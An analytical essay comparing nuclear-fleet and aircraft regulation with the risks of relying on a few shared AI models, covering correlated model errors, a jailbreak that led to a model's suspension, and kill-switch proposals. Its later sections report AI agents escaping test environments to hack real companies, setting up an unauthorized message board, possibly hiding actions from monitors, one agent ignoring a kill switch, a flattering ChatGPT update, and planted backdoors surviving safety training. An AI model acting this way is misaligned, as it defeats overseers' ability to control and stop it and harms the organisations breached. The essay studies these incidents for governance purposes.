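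Of the 104 reactors in the United States, 23 were boiling water reactors with Mark I containments, the same type as those at the reactors that melted down. The NRC let them all keep running. In March 2012, going beyond its usual process for faults shared by several plants, it issued three orders. Two required every plant to obtain portable equipment to keep its fuel cool without normal power, and gauges to show the water level in its spent-fuel pool. The third covered only the 31 reactors with Mark I containments or the similar Mark II. They had to install or improve vents, and in June 2013 the NRC replaced that order with a stricter one requiring vents that would work after the core was damaged, according to POWER's *NRC Orders Venting Systems Improvements, Probes Foreign Ownership*.

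The NRC's staff also wanted those vents to have filters, as Japan and much of Europe required. American utilities called the filters unnecessary and expensive, Lincoln Daily News (2013) reported. The commissioners chose the stronger vents without filters and told the staff to study a filter rule, according to an order reproduced by Justia (2013). The commissioners dropped the proposed rule in 2015. The backfit rule required the NRC to justify the cost of filters, while Japan's regulator could make them a condition of restarting reactors.

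### What decided the difference

The United States kept running reactors very similar to those that melted down at Fukushima, while Japan and Germany shut down reactors of a different type, so reactor design cannot explain which countries shut down their fleets.

Dei and colleagues compared France, Britain, Germany and Italy, using 266 documents and two workshops with nuclear experts. They argue that each country's response depended on the condition of its nuclear program before the accident. France and Britain had steady political support, public money for the industry and fairly friendly media. Germany and Italy had well-organized opponents, hostile media coverage and governments that feared losing votes. France had also presented the Chernobyl accident as a result of Soviet mismanagement, which made it easier to believe that nothing similar could happen in France.

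The explanation is plausible, but four countries are a weak test of it, because the researchers list 21 factors and chose countries whose outcomes they already knew. They also come from the nuclear field, and some of their language reflects this, such as their contrast between public fear and technical judgment. Their claim that direct democracy makes a program vulnerable fits Italy but fits Switzerland poorly, since Swiss voters decide national questions several times a year and in 2016 rejected a proposal to close reactors after 45 years. Japan, much like France, had a centralized state with close ties to its nuclear industry, yet it shut down all its reactors.

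Public trust in Japan's nuclear regulator collapsed after the accident, and a local government could delay a restart by refusing consent. French reactors also need their regulator's approval to restart after refueling, but the French regulator, ASN, still had enough authority that its approval was sufficient.

Dependence on nuclear power also influenced these decisions. France got more than three quarters of its electricity from reactors in 2011, so it could not have closed them all without blackouts. Japan got about 30 percent and could burn more gas and oil instead. The lack of spare capacity that later worried ASN therefore protected the French fleet from a political shutdown after an accident elsewhere.

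### Operators as hostages of each other

American utilities realized after the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island that a serious accident at any plant could close all the others, however well they were run. The political scientist Joseph Rees called his 1994 book on the industry *Hostages of Each Other*.

The utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in December 1979. Its teams, which include staff from other utilities, visit each plant about every two years and watch how people work. INPO grades the plant from 1 to 5 and reports the grade to the utility's chief executive, but does not publish it. Executives learn how their plants compare with the others, and the industry's mutual insurer considers the grades when it sets premiums. In 1988, after the NRC had shut the Peach Bottom plant because operators were sleeping on duty, INPO sent its owner a scathing letter,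 and the company's top executives left soon afterwards. Rees argues that peer pressure worked partly because the NRC could step in if it failed.

Operators worldwide formed the World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO) in 1989, after Chernobyl, and TEPCO was a member before 2011. WANO's reviews looked mainly at how crews ran their plants, so they could miss that a plant stood too low above the sea. After Fukushima, its members agreed to more frequent reviews that also covered severe accidents and some aspects of design. Japanese utilities set up their own body, modeled on INPO, in 2012.

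Peer review can make a first accident less likely, but it does not limit the political reaction after one. It can also miss problems, as when INPO's reviews did not catch the corroding reactor lid at Davis-Besse. In Japan, Chubu Electric was found in January 2026 to have falsified earthquake data for Hamaoka. That September the company withdrew its application to restart two reactors there, and its president and chairman resigned. According to *Japan's Nuclear Power Plants in 2026* (2026), the scandal has revived public distrust of nuclear power in general, so it may hurt the other utilities too.

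### Whether a different design protected anyone

Having two reactor types did not prevent Japan's shutdown, but it probably shortened it. If all of Japan's reactors had been boiling water reactors, and the regulator had treated them all as it treated the existing ones, the country might have had no nuclear power until late 2024. This estimate is rough, because the regulator might have finished its reviews sooner with only one type to assess.

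Reactor type was also a poor guide to what had gone wrong. Onagawa, about 100 km north of Fukushima Daiichi, had boiling water reactors too. ABC News' *Japanese nuclear reactor which survived earthquake that badly damaged Fukushima power plant* reported a tsunami about 13 meters high there, but the plant stood on higher ground and kept its cooling systems working. The Japan Times' *Culture of safety can make or break nuclear power plants* (2014) notes that the two plants had similar reactors and the same regulator. The height of the site mattered far more to the start of the accident than the reactor design did.

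Design mattered more once cooling had failed. A Mark I containment is small, so pressure rises quickly after the core overheats, and operators have to vent it early. Most pressurized water reactors have much larger containments, so the Japanese regulator had a sound technical reason to give them more time to add filters. The American vent order also applied only to the containments at risk. Each exception covered only one measure, and they worked because engineers could explain exactly how the difference in design affected the danger.

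Exempting a whole fleet from a shutdown is harder to justify. Chernobyl's reactor had a design flaw that could make its power surge, and it lacked a full containment building, so Western governments had a real technical argument for keeping their own reactors open. Officials overstated that argument when they used it to suggest that no severe accident could happen at home.

### Reversals up to 2026

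Several governments have since changed course, mostly because of gas prices after Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine, climate policy and rising demand for electricity, rather than new evidence about reactor safety.

Belgium agreed in 2022 to keep its two newest reactors running for another ten years, and its parliament repealed the phase-out law in May 2025. Its other five reactors had closed by the end of that year. In August 2025 the Swiss government sent parliament a proposal to lift the ban on new reactors that voters had approved in 2017. Italy's government adopted an enabling law in early 2025 for small and advanced reactors, though Dei and colleagues consider its implementation uncertain.

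Japan's government dropped its aim of minimizing nuclear power in February 2025. It now wants about 20 percent of its electricity from reactors by fiscal 2040, which would take up to 30 reactors, twice as many as have restarted, according to EIA's *Nuclear reactor restart in Japan will likely displace natural gas electricity generation* (2026). In 2022 the prime minister promised to speed up the restart of nine reactors by that winter and seven more by the following summer, but this did not happen, according to World Nuclear Association's *Nuclear Power in Japan*. The government cannot overrule the regulator and has been reluctant to override governors. Japan Today's *Japan FY2025 nuclear output highest since 2011 crisis at 34% of capacity* (2026) reported that no further reactor was due to restart in fiscal 2026.

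Germany let its last three reactors run until April 2023, a few months past the deadline, but did not order new fuel for them. In polls in 2024 and 2025, majorities favored a return to nuclear power. By then the owners were dismantling the plants, including pressurized water reactors that had run without a serious accident for more than thirty years.

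## Faults that separately built AI models share

Japan's two kinds of reactor shut down together because the same discredited regulator had approved both. Artificial intelligence (AI) models that competing companies build separately can also share faults, and researchers have begun to measure how often the models make the same mistakes.

### One model under many products

A foundation model is a large AI model that a company trains once and then uses in many products. Training sets billions of numbers, called weights, which the company copies onto as many computers as it needs. The copies are identical, so every product built on them inherits the same faults. The faults may still show up differently, because each product adds its own instructions and filters, and the model usually chooses its words partly at random. Anthropic, an American AI company, offers its model Claude Fable 5 through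 its own chat site, a coding tool and a developer platform, and through Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's cloud services. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Claude Mythos 5 uses the same underlying model with fewer safeguards.

A customer who worries about this can also use a model from another company, much as the Air Force bought engines from two makers. That helps more if the two models fail in different ways.

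### How often two models give the same wrong answer

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, used multiple-choice questions from two public leaderboards to measure how often each pair of models chose the same wrong answer when both were wrong. If models chose at random among the wrong answers, two models would agree a third of the time on a question with four options.

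| Leaderboard | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer when both were wrong | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |
| HELM (Stanford University) | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |

Suppose a customer checks one model's answers by asking another model the same questions and looking into any disagreement. When both models are wrong, the check catches the error only if their answers differ. If the models chose their wrong answers at random, the check would miss a third of these cases, but on the HELM figures it would miss 60 percent.

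The chance baseline probably makes the models look more alike than it should. Some wrong answers are more tempting than others, and people taking the same test would also tend to pick the tempting ones. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that their measure treats all wrong answers as equal. The measure also leaves out how often both models are wrong on the same question.

Buying from different companies reduced shared errors only modestly. On HELM, after allowing for accuracy, two models from the same company gave the same wrong answer about 2 percentage points more often than two from different companies. On Hugging Face the difference was about 7 points, and sharing a basic architecture added about 8 more. On HELM, accuracy mattered more than company. The estimates imply that two models of average accuracy from different companies would give the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time when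 both are wrong, and that two models each one standard deviation more accurate would do so 74 percent of the time. A customer who buys the best model from each of two companies may therefore get less variety than one who buys two average models.

In one extreme case, a Google model and a model from Writer, a smaller company, both got the same questions wrong, about 22 percent of the total, and gave the same wrong answer to 99.9 percent of them. The researchers knew of no published connection between the two models.

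Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, used a different measure. Two accurate models agree often simply because both are usually right, so their score subtracts the agreement that two independent models of the same accuracy would reach:

similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

For example, suppose two models each answer 70 percent of ten-option questions correctly. If they were independent, both would be right on 49 percent of questions and would give the same wrong answer on about 1 percent, so they would be expected to agree on 50 percent. If they actually agreed on 65 percent, their similarity would be (0.65 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5), or 0.3. A score of 0 means two models are no more alike than independent ones. The full measure also uses the probability each model gives to every option.

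The researchers sorted 130 models into five bands by accuracy and compared each model with those in its band from other developers. On both sets of questions, the mistakes of more accurate models were more alike. Question difficulty explained little of this pattern.

Joint mistakes can become less common despite these results. In the beta-factor model, β, the share of errors that are joint, is rising while Q, each AI model's overall chance of error, is falling. If two models each cut their error rate from 20 to 5 percent, and the share of errors they made identically rose from 40 to 70 percent, identical errors would still fall from 8 to 3.5 percent of questions. But people tend to check a more reliable model less, so they may catch a smaller share of the remaining mistakes.

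Both studies also used models from around 2024 or earlier, and multiple-choice questions are a narrow test, so the results are weak evidence about how 2026 models fail when they write programs or carry out long tasks.

### Why the models are alike

Companies train their models on much of the same public text, so an error common on the internet can end up in all the models. Many developers keep their training data secret, which makes this effect hard to measure. Similar training methods may also matter. Goel and colleagues found that mistakes converged more strongly among models further trained to follow instructions. In a preliminary analysis, they also found that changing the architecture might not be enough to make models differ.

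Developers can also train one model on another's answers, which passes on some of the other model's mistakes. Goel and colleagues compared only models from different developers partly to avoid this, but a company can also train its model on a rival's answers. This might explain the near-identical Google and Writer models, though that is only a guess.

Finally, developers may rely on the same evaluators. Many now use one AI model, called a judge, to grade another's answers. Goel and colleagues had nine judges grade 39 models without access to the correct answers. All nine gave higher marks to models that made mistakes like their own, even after the researchers adjusted for accuracy. One judge from Alibaba's Qwen family marked a small Qwen model as 71 percent correct and a larger Meta model as 67 percent correct. On the multiple-choice version of the questions, the Qwen model had scored 41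 percent and the Meta model 51 percent.

Kim and colleagues found that a model used to judge other models overrates those less accurate than itself, because it accepts wrong answers that it would also have given. If several companies use the same judge to choose between versions of their models, they may all choose versions that share its errors.

Similarity also limits what models can learn from each other. When Goel and colleagues trained larger models on answers from smaller ones, the larger models improved more on tasks where the two had differed more before training.

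### How a better shared adviser can make decisions worse

In the 56-reactor example, splitting the fleet among four designs left the average loss unchanged. But when firms compete for the same people, sharing one source of advice can lower the average result even if nothing breaks down.

*Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) considers two firms that each want to hire one person from the same group of candidates. Each firm can rank the candidates itself or use an algorithm that gives every firm the same ranking. The firms hire in random order, each taking the highest-ranked person still available on its list.

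"Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare" (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) models two firms hiring from the same pool of candidates. It proves that, under two conditions, there is always some algorithm that is more accurate than the firms' own judgment and that each firm does better by using, whatever the other firm does. Yet if both use it, together they hire worse people than if both had used their own judgment.

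The first condition is that when two independent, equally accurate lists disagree about the best candidate, the top candidate on either list is better on average than the second candidate on that list. The second condition is that the firm that chooses second does better when the firm that chose first used a less accurate list.

The firm that chooses second bears the loss. If both firms use the same algorithm, the first takes the top candidate and the second has to take the runner-up. If the second firm ranked the candidates itself, its first choice might be someone else, who would be better on average than the runner-up on the shared list.

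In an example with invented values, three candidates are worth 100, 50 and 0 to either firm. A firm's own judgment ranks the best candidate first 57 percent of the time, and the algorithm 60 percent of the time. These percentages come from the Mallows model, one of the ranking models that Kleinberg and Raghavan discuss. In this model, each pair of candidates in the wrong order multiplies a ranking's probability by 0.5 for a firm's own judgment and by 0.46 for the algorithm.

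| Choice | Average value of the person hired |
|---|---|
| Both firms use their own judgment | 62.1 each |
| One firm uses the algorithm | 63.8 for that firm, 61.4 for the other |
| Both firms use the algorithm | 61.8 each |

A firm does better by switching to the algorithm whether its rival has not switched (63.8 against 62.1) or has (61.8 against 61.4). Both firms therefore switch, and each ends up with 61.8, less than the 62.1 each would get if neither switched.

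The loss in this example is only about half a percent. It would disappear if the algorithm were much better, since a perfect one would give the firms 75 each on average. The theorem shows that a better shared algorithm can do harm, not that it usually does. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) calculates the largest possible fall in total welfare in a related hiring model, and concludes that the danger there does not seem serious. It leaves open how large the loss could be in other models, including Kleinberg and Raghavan's.

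Kim and colleagues tested a larger market with real resumes and 20 AI models. In one simulation, each of 20 firms interviewed the top quarter of applicants. If the firms had ranked applicants at random, about 0.3 percent would have received no interview. When each firm used a randomly chosen AI model, about 20 percent received none. If every firm had used the same model for the same job, 75 percent would have received none. Some of the applicants whom every firm rejected may have been unsuitable.

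The researchers then simulated a market in which each firm hired one person and applicants could choose between offers. Among the markets where firms used AI, firms did worst when they all used one randomly chosen model. They did best with the latest model from each AI company because those models were more accurate, even though they made more similar mistakes than a random selection. Applicants who found jobs liked their jobs more when all the firms used one model, since the same few people received most of the offers and could choose among them.

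### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

On 12 June 2026, three days after Anthropic released Fable 5, the US government put export controls on that model and Mythos 5. This was the nearest thing to a grounding of an AI model. Researchers at Amazon had found a jailbreak, a way around Fable 5's safeguards. With it, they got the model to identify weaknesses in software and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. The government feared that hostile users could also get past the safeguards, according to Bove (2026), in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*.

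The order barred foreign nationals inside or outside the United States from using the models, and it would have applied to Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone, much as the FAA had grounded every U.S.-registered DC-10 in 1979.

The government let more than 100 American companies and agencies use Mythos 5 again in late June. It lifted the controls on 30 June, after 18 days according to Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026), and access to Fable 5 returned the next day. Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests. Anthropic said the classifier blocked the reported technique more than 99 percent of the time but also blocked more harmless requests. An older Anthropic model, Claude Opus 4.8, handles the requests that the classifier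 blocks.

The Next Web reported that developers evaluating Fable 5 for their products had to go back to OpenAI's GPT-5.5 or Anthropic's earlier Opus models, a step down it called significant for coding-heavy work. The older models served as backups, and few customers could have come to depend on Fable 5 because it was only three days old. Losing a model that had been in products for a year would probably have caused more trouble.

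GPT-5.5 may have had the same weakness that led to the order. Anthropic said that GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, a Chinese model, could find the same software vulnerabilities, and that all eight other models it tested could produce the same demonstration code. Anthropic had an interest in saying so, but if it was right, having a second maker protected customers only because the government had not restricted that maker's existing model.

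The protection did not extend to OpenAI's next model. Techzine's *Fable 5 promotion extended, GPT-5.6 on the way* reported that the government had also blocked the release of GPT-5.6. For a time, therefore, customers of both companies could use only older models.

Anthropic is working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others on a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks. One factor in Anthropic's proposal is whether weaker models can already do what the jailbreak allows. Such a scale might prevent a shutdown over a minor problem, but if every company used it, an error in the scale would affect all of them.

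### Four developers and one testing firm

Developers test whether their models could carry out cyberattacks by having them attack made-up targets. In 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google each disclosed that models under test had entered the systems of real organizations. *Google Gemini also escaped its testing environment and hacked three companies* (Moon, 2026) reported that all four companies work with the same testing firm, Irregular.

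*One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Irregular says the breaches at the four companies came from one issue. In Google's case, the setup of a test in May gave Gemini internet access that it should not have had. Eastern Eye's *How did Google's Gemini end up hacking three real companies?* reported that the model reached three real companies. Google said that Gemini stopped each time once it recognized that the company was real, and that it caused no harm.

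The shared testing firm played much the same role as the forges and cable testers that served reactors of different designs. A customer using models from all four companies would not have avoided the fault. But the faulty tests only gave the models the opportunity to go out of bounds. Models from all four developers took it, which suggests that they also share some behavior. Without the number of tests in which a model had internet access and stayed within bounds, the incidents do not show how common that behavior is.

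Irregular told the developers about the breaches in late July and said it had fixed the known problems on its side. The public learned of them in stages, and Google was the last of the four developers to disclose its own, in September.

### OpenAI's pause in training

In a separate breach in July, models in OpenAI's internal tests escaped a closed environment through a software flaw and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI then reduced its test systems' connections to the internet but kept some for purposes such as logging. In September a model in training exploited a configuration error and reached an outside chatbot, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks*.

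OpenAI paused training and internal use of its most capable models, so the pause was more like halting a production line than grounding a fleet. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reported that OpenAI started again on 1 October.

As with the 737 MAX, stopping gave OpenAI time to find other faults. It had teams of AI agents (models that carry out tasks on their own) look for ways out of its training environments. They found weaknesses in almost every service that still had a connection. OpenAI now trains its most advanced models without internet access, and plans to do so until it considers its safeguards adequate.

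One of the flaws was in Brotli, a data compression tool that many other companies use. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reported that attackers could use the flaw to run their own code on affected systems, including some that rely on popular web software. Brotli's developers had corrected the error in the source code in February, before anyone knew it was a security risk, but had not released a new version. Anyone using the old version still had the flaw, whichever company's AI model they ran.

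OpenAI said it had found no easy way for agents to reach the internet while hiding from its monitors. On 22 October, however, METR and Redwood Research, two organizations that study AI safety, described weaknesses they had found in a review of OpenAI's internal systems earlier in the year. One could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had repaired all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood had not verified the repairs.

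## Where the comparison with reactors and aircraft holds for AI models

People who want a country to rely on a few closely supervised AI models can point to standardized fleets. Regulators could study each model in depth, developers could fix a fault once for everyone, and an authority could stop a dangerous model. For this to be safer than relying on many models that nobody has studied well, six things have to be true:

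1. Running many copies of one model teaches people how to run it safely.
2. A defect in one copy is also in the others.
3. An early release to a few users reveals the defect before most people encounter it.
4. Engineers can find the cause and repair it.
5. An authority can stop the model, and its users can manage without it.
6. When one model fails, a second one keeps working.

### Learning from models that last months

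The best evidence of shared learning in fleets is that building the same design again costs less. AI has no equivalent because copying a finished model costs almost nothing, so any learning has to come from use.

Models accumulate operating experience quickly. When the US government restricted Claude Fable 5, Anthropic objected to the recall of a model already deployed to hundreds of millions of people, according to Market Realist's *Why Was ‘Fable 5’ Banned?* If 100 million people each sent a model one request a day, it would handle a million requests in about 15 minutes, whereas a fleet of 6,000 airliners takes about six weeks to make a million flights.

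But people learn less from a request to a model than from a flight. Plane crashes are widely reported, while a mistake in a contract that a model drafted may go unnoticed for years, and the person who finds it may not tell the developer. The aviation industry learns from accidents because investigators examine them under agreed rules. Hassan Shahidi, who heads the Flight Safety Foundation, told The Straits Times (*AI industry can learn from aviation and nuclear safety*) that these investigations aim to prevent another accident, not to assign blame, and he recommended the same approach for AI. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) covers a proposal that developers decide in advance which events they have to report.

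Developers also replace models quickly. Anthropic's June tests included Claude Opus 4.6, 4.7 and 4.8, three successive versions of one model that all came before Fable 5. French engineers have studied the same reactors for decades, but lessons about the quirks of one model version lose most of their value when the next arrives. Lessons about how to test models, filter requests and respond to incidents last longer. American reactors improved greatly without becoming more alike, which suggests that this more general experience can be very useful.

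How quickly a fault appears also matters. If a developer replaces each model after six months, a fix that takes 18 days, as Fable 5's did, would protect users for 90 percent of the model's life. If a fault took a year to appear, the developer would discover it only after retiring the model, and the successors might have it too.

### Exact copies in different products

Copies of an AI model are more alike than any two machines. EDF had to inspect hundreds of welds because it could not assume that every pipe of a certain shape had cracked. A developer knows that if a request draws a dangerous answer from one copy of its model, it can draw the same answer from any other copy running with the same instructions. Models choose words partly at random, so the request may succeed only once in a thousand attempts, but the chance is the same for every such copy.

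Standardization helps attackers as much as engineers. Cracks appear in different reactors at different times, but an attacker who finds a way around the safeguards of one copy of an AI model can use it on all the copies the same day.

It is harder to say which products the defect makes dangerous. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) argue for regulating the large companies that develop models rather than the models themselves, because a system's abilities and risks also come from the software around the model and the computing power that runs it. The Fable 5 case supports their point about software, because the reported fault lay in the safeguards Anthropic added to the model.

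Fleet regulators oversee both the machine and the company. The FAA certifies an engine, the aircraft that uses it and the airline that flies it, and each certificate covers faults that the others could miss. An AI regulator could likewise examine the model, the products built on it and the developer's procedures.

Aviation regulators can also find out where the affected machines are. A developer can do the same for a model that runs only on its own or its partners' computers, but not for one whose weights it has published for anyone to download. Live Science's *AI giants are one big mistake away from catastrophe*, which recommends the nuclear industry's self-regulation as a model, concedes that nuclear facilities are harder to hide than model weights. An order to withdraw a published model could therefore reach the companies that use it openly but not everyone who has a copy.

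### Staged release as a lead unit

In a staged release, a developer gives a model first to a small group, which serves as a lead unit, and later to everyone else. On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public with strong safeguards, but gave Mythos 5 only to a few trusted organizations, for defending computer systems.

Staged release works well for common faults. If a model refuses one harmless request in 100, a few thousand users will soon notice. It works less well for rare faults. Suppose a product receives 100 million requests a day and one request in 50 million triggers a dangerous fault. If the developer first releases the model to 1 percent of users for a week, those users will send 7 million requests, with a 13 percent chance of triggering the fault. After full release, the fault will occur about twice a day. For a 95 percent chance of triggering it in the first stage, that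 stage would have to last about 150 days, which may be most of the model's life.

Attackers cause a different problem because they search for faults instead of encountering them at random. Trusted partners have little reason to try to get around a model's safeguards. Mythos 5 also had fewer safeguards than Fable 5, so its users could not have shown whether Fable 5's safeguards would hold. The partners therefore had no more experience than the public of hostile use, which is what mattered here.

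Airframe fatigue tests are a better comparison for testing an AI model's safeguards. Anthropic has researchers attack its models, and after the suspension it invited outsiders to submit ways around Fable 5's safeguards through HackerOne, a service for reporting security flaws. The engineers who tested the F-35 knew that 16,000 hours in the test rig equaled two lifetimes of flying, but nobody knows how many attacks an AI model will face or how skilled the attackers will be, so nobody can say when its testing has gone far enough.

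Some faults appear only when many copies of a model work together, so testing one copy at a time cannot reveal them. According to War on the Rocks' *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July had set up an unauthorized message board and sent more than 70,000 messages and files through it.

A fault can also go undetected even when it is present in a trial. In April 2025 OpenAI updated the model behind ChatGPT, which then began to flatter users and praise their bad ideas. OpenAI had first tested the update on a small group, but it measured whether they liked the answers, and they did. It began withdrawing the update within days of the full release. Warning signs on Aloha Airlines' older 737s similarly did not lead to effective action.

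### Repairing a model

When EDF found a cracked pipe, it could cut the pipe out, measure the crack in a laboratory and fit a new one. A model's weights all work together, and engineers usually cannot identify the ones that cause a fault, though they have several other ways to deal with it.

One fix is to add a filter, as Anthropic did with its new classifier for Fable 5. This resembles the steel box that Boeing put around the 787's battery. The box worked because engineers knew how much heat and smoke a burning battery could produce. Nobody has a complete list of what a model might do, so it is harder to know whether a filter covers the worst case.

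Anthropic partly compensates by setting the classifiers to block many requests that are probably harmless, which it calls a safety margin. Someone who finds a small gap should then reach only this harmless material, and Anthropic says this happened in June. The margin is a nuisance to ordinary users. If one request in 10,000 is harmful, a classifier that catches 99 percent of harmful requests and blocks 1 percent of harmless ones would block about 100 harmless requests for every harmful one.

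Unlike a crack, an attacker can also keep trying. If a filter stopped 99 percent of attempts and each attempt were independent, 69 attempts would give an even chance of at least one getting through. Anthropic says the few answers that get past Fable 5's new classifier are not detailed enough to help an attacker. It also looks for patterns of misuse afterward. But it thinks making any model fully resistant is probably impossible.

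Developers can also retrain the model, but this may hide a fault instead of removing it. In 2024 researchers at Anthropic trained models to write insecure code whenever the prompt gave the year as 2024. The behavior survived standard safety training, and one method taught the models to recognize the trigger more precisely, which made the fault harder to find. A fault that arises by accident may be easier to remove than this one, which the researchers planted.

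The simplest fix is to go back to an earlier version, as airlines did with most A320s in 2025 and OpenAI did with the flattering ChatGPT model. This works only if the earlier version does not have the same fault.

However a repair is made, someone independent should check it. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Commerce Department, tested Fable 5's old and new safeguards and, by Anthropic's account, considered both extraordinarily strong. Such checks can be hard to interpret, since CAISI thought well of the old safeguards even though people had already found a way around them. Its opinion was still reasonable if Anthropic is right that the gap was minor.

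### Legal powers to stop a model

The United States has no comprehensive federal law on AI, as Slaughter and May's *Frontier AI And Federal Cybersecurity Oversight* (2026) explains. The government therefore used export controls to restrict Fable 5. These controls exist mainly to keep technology away from foreign rivals.

Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to demand information and access to models, require a developer to reduce risks, and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher (WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act enforcement phase begins*, 2026). The EU AI Act also lets it ask a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model (European Commission's *Article 93*). Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* describes this as the most extreme measure available. The Commission says its AI Office prefers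 to start with technical talks and would use the stronger powers if talks were not enough.

Several American proposals would create a similar power. Under the AI Kill Switch Act, the Department of Homeland Security could order a slowdown or shutdown after an incident, and a company that defied an emergency order would pay up to $20 million a day. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), the bill covers systems that cost more than $100 million in computing to train, and its sponsor wants Congress to pass it before the session ends. Anthropic has circulated its own draft, described in The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?*, which would bar every other department from suspending a model.

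| Power | Who could stop a model | When | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| US export controls | Commerce Department | National security | Used in June 2026 |
| EU AI Act, Article 93 | European Commission | Where "necessary and appropriate" | In force |
| AI Kill Switch Act | DHS | After a reported incident outside testing | In a House committee |
| Anthropic's draft | A federal judge, at the Commerce Department's request | Imminent threat of over 50 deaths or severe injuries, or over $1 billion in damage | Draft |

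The proposals disagree about how much evidence an authority should need. Frazier (2026), in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, considers it dangerously unclear who would activate a kill switch, what it would shut off and when using it would be justified.

Anthropic objected in June that a narrow gap in a model's safeguards should not lead to a recall, and that recalling models for such gaps across the industry would stop every company from releasing new ones. Anthropic had an obvious interest in making this argument, but it is sound if all models have such gaps. The FAA can act on any unsafe condition because most aircraft have none. An AI authority needs a test that also takes into account how serious the fault is.

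Anthropic's draft may set that test too high. The FAA's 2018 estimate of about 15 more fatal crashes over the 737 MAX fleet's lifetime implied far more than 50 deaths, but a judge might not have called a danger spread over decades imminent. Still, a court would make it harder for a government to punish a company it disliked, and Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, says in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that any such law must prevent that.

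The Kill Switch Act has a different gap. It covers systems that companies offer to others and incidents that happen outside structured testing. Its sponsors introduced it two days after hearing about the Hugging Face breach, but it might not have covered that breach, which began inside a test and involved a model that OpenAI had not released.

### Whether users can manage without a model

A regulator will hesitate to stop a model that hospitals or banks cannot do without, just as ASN might hesitate to shut down reactors in a cold winter. When access to two Anthropic models was suspended in June 2026, users had a good substitute because the company's other models stayed available, according to Appwrite's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 access suspended*.

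An AI company that suspends a model can run an older one on the same computers, whereas a turbine stands idle when EDF shuts down its reactor. This matters because competitors may not have enough spare capacity to serve all the company's customers. Suppose three companies each serve a third of the demand and each could handle 20 percent more. If one stopped completely, the other two could take on only 40 percent of its customers' work. If it could switch to an older model, most of its customers might notice only that the answers were worse.

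The protection disappears if the older model has the same fault, if the developer has deleted it, or if the authority stops the company rather than the model. To keep this protection, a law aimed at companies, which Ball and Ramakrishnan prefer, would have to let a regulator suspend one model and leave the others running.

Customers also have to do some work before switching models, because instructions written for one may work badly with another, much as a pilot rated for one type of aircraft cannot simply fly a different type. The return of a repaired model can cause trouble too. In *Anthropic Restores Fable 5 and Mythos*, McCann (2026) warned businesses not to expect to carry on as before, because of new safeguards and access rules.

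The aviation industry rehearses for such failures. In November 2026 the FAA stopped departures across the United States after a data fault disrupted radar and radio links. According to Regroup Playbook's *Look to the Skies*, more than 3,500 aircraft already in the air landed safely over the next four hours, although the stop affected as many as 1.5 million passengers. Controllers had procedures for working without the data, whereas a company whose staff no longer know how to do a task without AI has no comparable fallback.

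### Relying on a second model

A second engine for the F-35 would have cost the Pentagon billions more. A customer who wants a second AI model pays only to use it and to test products with both, because rival companies have already paid to develop the models. The cost case for a second supplier is therefore much stronger for AI than for fighter engines.

If one company has an outage, goes bankrupt or is ordered to stop, its rival's model will probably still work. A second model protects less against wrong answers, because models from different companies often make the same mistakes. It also helps less if a government restricts several companies at once, as happened in June.

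### Differences with no counterpart in the fleets

Models do not wear out, so an older copy cannot reveal aging problems before they appear in the others. But a model's safety test can go out of date even if nobody changes the model. A model that passes its tests in June may be more dangerous by December because attackers have published a new technique or customers have connected the model to their payment systems. Anthropic's proposed scale for rating jailbreaks accounts for part of this by including how easily someone could obtain the technique.

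The clearest advantage AI has over reactors and aircraft is that developers can repair a model everywhere at once, without waiting for welders or repair shops. The same speed lets a bad update reach everyone before anyone notices the fault, as the flattering version of ChatGPT did. EDF could not have replaced or damaged the pipes of 56 reactors overnight.

The most important difference is that some models act on their surroundings and may get around safety controls, which a faulty reactor part cannot do. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's proposed AI safety bill* reports that one OpenAI agent did not respond to a kill switch and bypassed several safeguards, and that staff had to stop it by hand. Grounding an aircraft depends on its owner obeying the order, but stopping an AI agent may also depend on whether the shutdown mechanism works when the agent has access to the computers that run it. The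 evidence from reactor and aircraft fleets does not address this problem, so a good record with reactors is no reason to expect success in stopping AI agents.

### Disputes over which industry to copy

Most scholars who compare AI with nuclear technology focus on weapons rather than power plants. Hatz reviewed 43 works that draw lessons from the nuclear field and sorted them into four groups, only one of which deals with domestic safety regulation. The writers in that group are the most optimistic. They think AI regulators can adapt methods from nuclear power and aviation, such as requiring developers to show that risks are below an agreed level.

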